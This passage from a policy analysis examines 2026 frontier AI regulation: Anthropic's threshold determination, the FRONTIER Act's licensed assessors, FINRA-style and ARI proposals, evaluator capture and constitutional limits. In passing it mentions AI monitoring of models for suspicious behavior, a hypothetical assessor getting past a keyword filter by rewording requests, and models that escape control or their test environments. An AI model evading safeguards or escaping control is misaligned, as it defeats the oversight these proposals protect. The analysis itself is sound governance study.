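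The timing suggests that METR's criticism may have influenced Anthropic, but does not prove it. Anthropic had warned investors on November 2, three days before METR published, that it might soon meet the threshold. The share sale may also have mattered, because a company can be liable to investors if it misstates something important in a registration statement, which gives its lawyers a reason to check each sentence. Two days after the determination, Zinner had found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law may have helped bring about the kind of disclosure that people expect from the new AI laws.

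Anthropic could have kept insisting that the figure was below two, and most of the researchers who had studied its July models would have agreed. Instead, it made the more cautious judgment while the evidence was still disputed. TD's managers, by contrast, delayed acting on findings they knew were correct.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The policy commits it to ambitious security research and to an "eyes on everything" system, which would record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behavior by employees or models. Anthropic must also assess its models' tendencies systematically and become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It must describe the status of this work in risk reports that at least one disinterested outside expert reviews.

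The industry-wide recommendations for the same threshold are much stricter. A developer should be able to make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading government could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its chief executive could not bypass the rules. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally. It said in its November 10 filing that it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

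### How much the record can support

Anthropic's experience somewhat supports the prediction that reviews become routine unless an outsider reads them. METR found a miscounted survey answer, a weak argument and an understated estimate in reports Anthropic had already prepared for publication. But METR's reviews were slow. The one about automated research appeared nearly three months after the report it criticized, and a developer can release several models in that time.

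The record is much weaker evidence that legal penalties make promises vaguer. Anthropic loosened its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it cited competition, testing and politics as its reasons, and the policy was voluntary. Anthropic's compliance framework would be better evidence of the law's effect.

Developers that invite criticism are probably unusual. A developer that lets METR work in its offices for eleven weeks may care more about its policy than one that publishes a framework because a statute requires it, like the plants in Short and Toffel's study that volunteered without a threat. Anthropic's conduct is therefore weak evidence of what a reluctant company would do.

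The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, which began in 2026, could produce evidence that the companies did not choose to share, though an open investigation is not a finding against either of them. Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that developers should have to submit their tests and risk reports to independent evaluators.

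## Proposals for an outside judge of adequacy

None of the three state laws lets an official reject a developer's framework for being too weak. Several proposals from 2026 would have someone outside the developer judge whether its framework is good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would give this job to private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. Google, its AI chief Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have backed an industry body modeled on FINRA. The advocacy group ARI wants the government to set the standard and judge compliance itself. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

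### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it had five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages that more than 200 state legislators had opposed because it would have overridden state AI laws.

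Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties increase with its size, and larger developers must also meet the duties of smaller ones.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
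| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish, follow and annually review a framework | Annual audit of compliance |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed assessor and respond to its reports | Assessment of adequacy at least every six months |

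A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. The bill's list of subjects resembles California's, but the Under Secretary could probably add more demanding requirements. According to the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, frameworks must conform to these requirements. The bill's section on frameworks does not expressly require this, although a court would probably read it together with the provision for minimum requirements.

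The annual audit checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own framework, as in Illinois. Only very large developers need an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

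This could be a lenient test. Suppose a model is expected to produce $100 billion in benefits and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes easily. Now suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, avoiding $5 billion in expected losses. The definition does not require the safeguard, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A "reasonably designed" standard probably would require it. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count, and a developer could profit from a model whose risks fall mostly on other people.

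Each IVO would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a license. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding every part of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. In practice, the IVO would apply a detailed definition of adequacy that it had proposed and the Under Secretary had approved. Two IVOs could use different methods and reach different conclusions about the same company.

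The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license in several situations:

- Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- It loses its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it has verified fail to reach the acceptable level.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It breaks its other duties under the bill.

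An IVO could keep its license after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the model failed because the developer did not make that correction. This would give IVOs a good reason to report weaknesses. However, the bill would protect them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proved by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

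### Whether a developer must reach the acceptable level

The bill does not expressly require a developer to reach the acceptable level or to follow an IVO's advice.

Suppose a very large developer protects a dangerous model with only a filter that blocks a fixed list of words. The IVO gets past the filter by rewording its requests, and sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. Within 14 days, the company must tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has a week to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion of it, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

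If the company truthfully answered that it planned to do nothing, it would have a good argument that it had complied. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation for offenses such as failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a report or misrepresenting something important in one. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that denied access for 90 days could owe up to $90 million. But the penalty provision does not list failing an assessment or rejecting a recommendation.

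Some of the bill's wording, however, suggests a duty to make corrections. It refers to "corrective action obligations" and directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The Under Secretary might be able to use those rules, or the minimum requirements for frameworks, to make corrections compulsory. A developer would probably challenge this in court, because Congress did not state the duty itself.

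The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals possible. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to prison. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", so the Secretary could argue that any serious existing risk qualifies, even if no disaster is close. A judge might instead give the word its ordinary, narrower meaning, and a company could then publicly fail its assessment and keep selling the model, though customers and investors would put pressure on it.

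King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it leaves technical judgments to specialists who can update their methods. But he points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on AI and avoid the IVO requirement because it has little revenue. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so developers that learned to build dangerous models with less computing power might escape the law. King would let either revenue or spending trigger the requirement, and would let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold as well as raise it.

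The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Neither appears to have acted on it by early December. If it passed, it would override much of the three state laws.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

FINRA is a private nonprofit that regulates brokers under the SEC's supervision. The Cato Institute traces this system to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" that it hoped never to use. The Maloney Act extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which led to FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers.

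Gaps in self-regulation by exchanges and brokers led Congress in 1975 to give the SEC more power to review and change the private bodies' rules, write its own rules and enforce the law directly. FINRA today is therefore much less self-governing than the term "self-regulatory organization" suggests.

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed a similar body for AI. Google adopted the idea in June, and Hassabis published his own version on July 14. Independent technical experts would review models, the industry would pay, and the government would supervise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but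 later required to release a model in the United States.

Bloomberg then reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would answer to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The report, published in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), left it unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it and how much the SEC would do. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's broadly similar proposal.

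*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a new body whose rules would bind every company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations. The body's staff would test models, including those for internal use only, and audit developers' practices from the choice of training data onward. A model would have to pass a set of safety evaluations before its developer could use or release it. A developer could appeal a finding to the body's board, then to a supervising agency, and finally to federal court.

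The board would decide what was adequate by approving the rules, but no rule could take effect without the agency's approval. The agency could also ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. He thinks the SEC has experience supervising such bodies but is poorly equipped to evaluate biological or cyber threats.

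The administration has not created such a body. It circulated a draft executive order calling for one, but work on the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On September 29, the White House announced a voluntary safety accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

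The accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). An auditor could find a framework inadequate without the public learning of it or the government gaining any new power to act. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board would need a statute to have powers like FINRA's.

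### ARI's federal standards

ARI proposes that a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for every framework. They would apply to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The standards would address five dangers: weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act against their developers' intentions or escape control.

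For each danger, a developer would have to explain how it tests its models and why those tests are sufficient. It would also set thresholds for adding safeguards and for notifying the government. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed schedule, using developers' commitments, government testing and independent research. It could change the technical requirements as safety science improved, but could not lower the margin of safety. Developers can relax their frameworks under the state laws, but this would prevent them from going below the federal minimum.

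Private IVOs could eventually conduct many of the compliance examinations, but only the government could judge whether a framework meets the federal standards. ARI considers judging adequacy a public policy decision because the findings also shape the next set of standards.

IVOs would take on compliance work in three phases, and only for dangers where the government certified that enough qualified organizations existed. In the first phase, the government would do all the examinations. In the second, the government and an IVO chosen by the developer would both examine the developer. In the third, one IVO chosen by the developer and another assigned by the government would do most of the work. The government would always keep a share of the examinations so that its staff could check the IVOs' results.

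ARI's plan gives the government more responsibility than the FRONTIER Act does, but the regulator would have to decide how much risk is acceptable when it wrote the first standards. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. It remains a proposal from an advocacy group, and ARI says its support for any bill will depend on the bill's wording.

### Anthropic's two proposals

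In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation. It would apply to companies that develop models using more than 10^25 training operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's enactment, these companies would have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see their unredacted risk reports and publish a review of the latest one, stating whether it disagreed with the developer's overall assessment of the risk.

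Anthropic warned that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, and that a common fund could pay them. It also listed ways to let a government agency block dangerous models, but did not choose among them. One option would let the agency act only on specified violations, such as an inadequate evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the risk. Under that option, the developer and its evaluator would largely decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

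On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, with no license or official standards, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

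The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI while denying the Commerce Department the power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should override state law only if it enacted a rigorous federal system. Hashim considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he thinks it is better on security, models that escape their test environments, and automated research.

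Anthropic's June framework included the option of requiring the government to go to court, so the draft did not contradict the framework on that point. But self-certified evaluators would encourage the evaluator shopping that Anthropic had warned about. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

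| Proposal | Who defines adequacy | Who judges a developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Congress in general terms, with detail from Commerce and each IVO | An IVO that the developer chooses | Referred to two House committees |
| FINRA-style body (Thomas's version) | The body's board, with a federal agency's approval | The body's staff, with appeals | No bill or order in force, and a draft order stalled |
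| ARI's plan | A federal regulator | The regulator | Proposal |
| Anthropic's June framework | Left open, with standards for evaluators | The developer and an independent evaluator, possibly with an agency | Proposal |
| Anthropic's October draft | No official standard | Self-certified evaluators, and a court if Commerce wants to block a model | Draft that Anthropic has promised to revise in part |

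### Capture and the verifier's fee

A regulator can come to serve the companies it oversees, which scholars call capture. A FINRA-style body is particularly prone to capture because the industry helps run it. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Thomas would also give independent members a majority, by two or three seats. Developers would elect the industry members, while a new independent member would need the support of most of the industry members and most of the sitting independent ones. Thomas thinks this approval rule would produce independent members whom companies respect, but it would also let the industry members reject a candidate they expected to be strict.

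FINRA regulates thousands of brokers, but an AI body might have fewer than ten members, which would find it easier to agree on undemanding rules. Thomas replies that companies want their rivals scrutinized and that every rule burdens some of them more than others, so at least one will usually want strict enforcement. This argument could hold for a rule that hurts one company, but it is much weaker for a rule that would slow all of them down. If the members failed to adopt such a rule, the main protection would be the supervising agency's power to write it.

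The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. It proposes that no industry money go toward defining what counts as safe, though companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Thomas would instead raise the money by charging companies that sell computing power, which would spread the cost among all their customers. Google sells computing power and also builds frontier models, so a frontier developer would still supply a significant share of the funding.

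Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it, so the IVO could face the same pressure as Promontory and the auditors in Gujarat. King argues that competition would reward expertise and that no IVO would risk its license with careless work. But developers may also prefer an IVO that is quick, cheap and easy to satisfy. The risk of losing a license deters careless work only if the Under Secretary can tell when an IVO has approved an inadequate safeguard, preferably before a disaster. The bill helps by letting the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings.

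ARI's proposal has the strongest protections on this point. Fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and no IVO could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. IVOs would rotate, and a large difference between two examinations would prompt a review. ARI also opposes protecting IVOs from lawsuits once the government relies mainly on their work. These measures closely resemble the combination that made auditors more truthful in Gujarat, though they would be harder to apply with only a few qualified IVOs.

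### Who has the expertise

The government would need skilled staff under all three designs. Even under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to judge whether an IVO's methods could detect a catastrophic risk. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licenses, but it omits the $100 million a year that the earlier draft would have authorized for CAISI.

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. He doubts Congress would let a government agency pay that much, but says a private body could. King expects IVOs to attract engineers who have left the leading developers. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. It believes the government can maintain deep expertise but may lack the staff to examine every developer continuously, so ARI would use IVOs mainly to handle the volume of examinations.

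The Council on Foreign Relations also points out that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and that a certificate can go out of date when a model changes. The FRONTIER Act would partly address the second problem by requiring an IVO to submit a new report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. Higher salaries and more frequent reports would not solve the first problem, the lack of a reliable test.

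A body with early access to every leading model would also be a valuable target for spies, and FINRA's experience offers little guidance on how to guard against them. Thomas would exclude foreign companies from the body's membership, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests.

### Constitutional limits on private regulators

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress generally cannot give a private organization power to coerce people without government supervision. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the merits. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would hold similar power over its members.

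The Cato Institute argues that having the government review every important decision undermines the reason for having a private regulator, because the private body becomes slower and more like a federal agency, as FINRA did. Cato would create several specialized private bodies, each under a different agency, to develop and run tests. A cybersecurity body, for example, might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Decisions to impose penalties or block models would stay with the government, or take effect only after a prompt independent review. Cato acknowledges that Congress would have to stop companies from seeking out the most lenient body.

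The Washington Legal Foundation's *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) makes a broader objection, that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how officials who exercise significant executive power must be appointed, usually through nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA's staff enforce federal law without such appointments. The foundation has made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

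Thomas designed his proposed body to address the nondelegation problem. A government agency would approve every rule, hear appeals and be able to enforce the rules itself. But the design does not meet Morgan's objection that executive power outside the president's control is unconstitutional, because only the board could remove its members. Thomas sees this restriction as protection from political interference now that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

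ARI's plan is much less vulnerable to these objections because the government would judge adequacy and impose every binding consequence. The FRONTIER Act is also less vulnerable than a FINRA-style body, since IVOs could recommend corrections but not order them. But a developer might therefore be free to ignore their recommendations. Congress could fix this without giving IVOs coercive power by letting the Under Secretary review an IVO's recommendation and order the developer to carry it out, subject to appeal in court.
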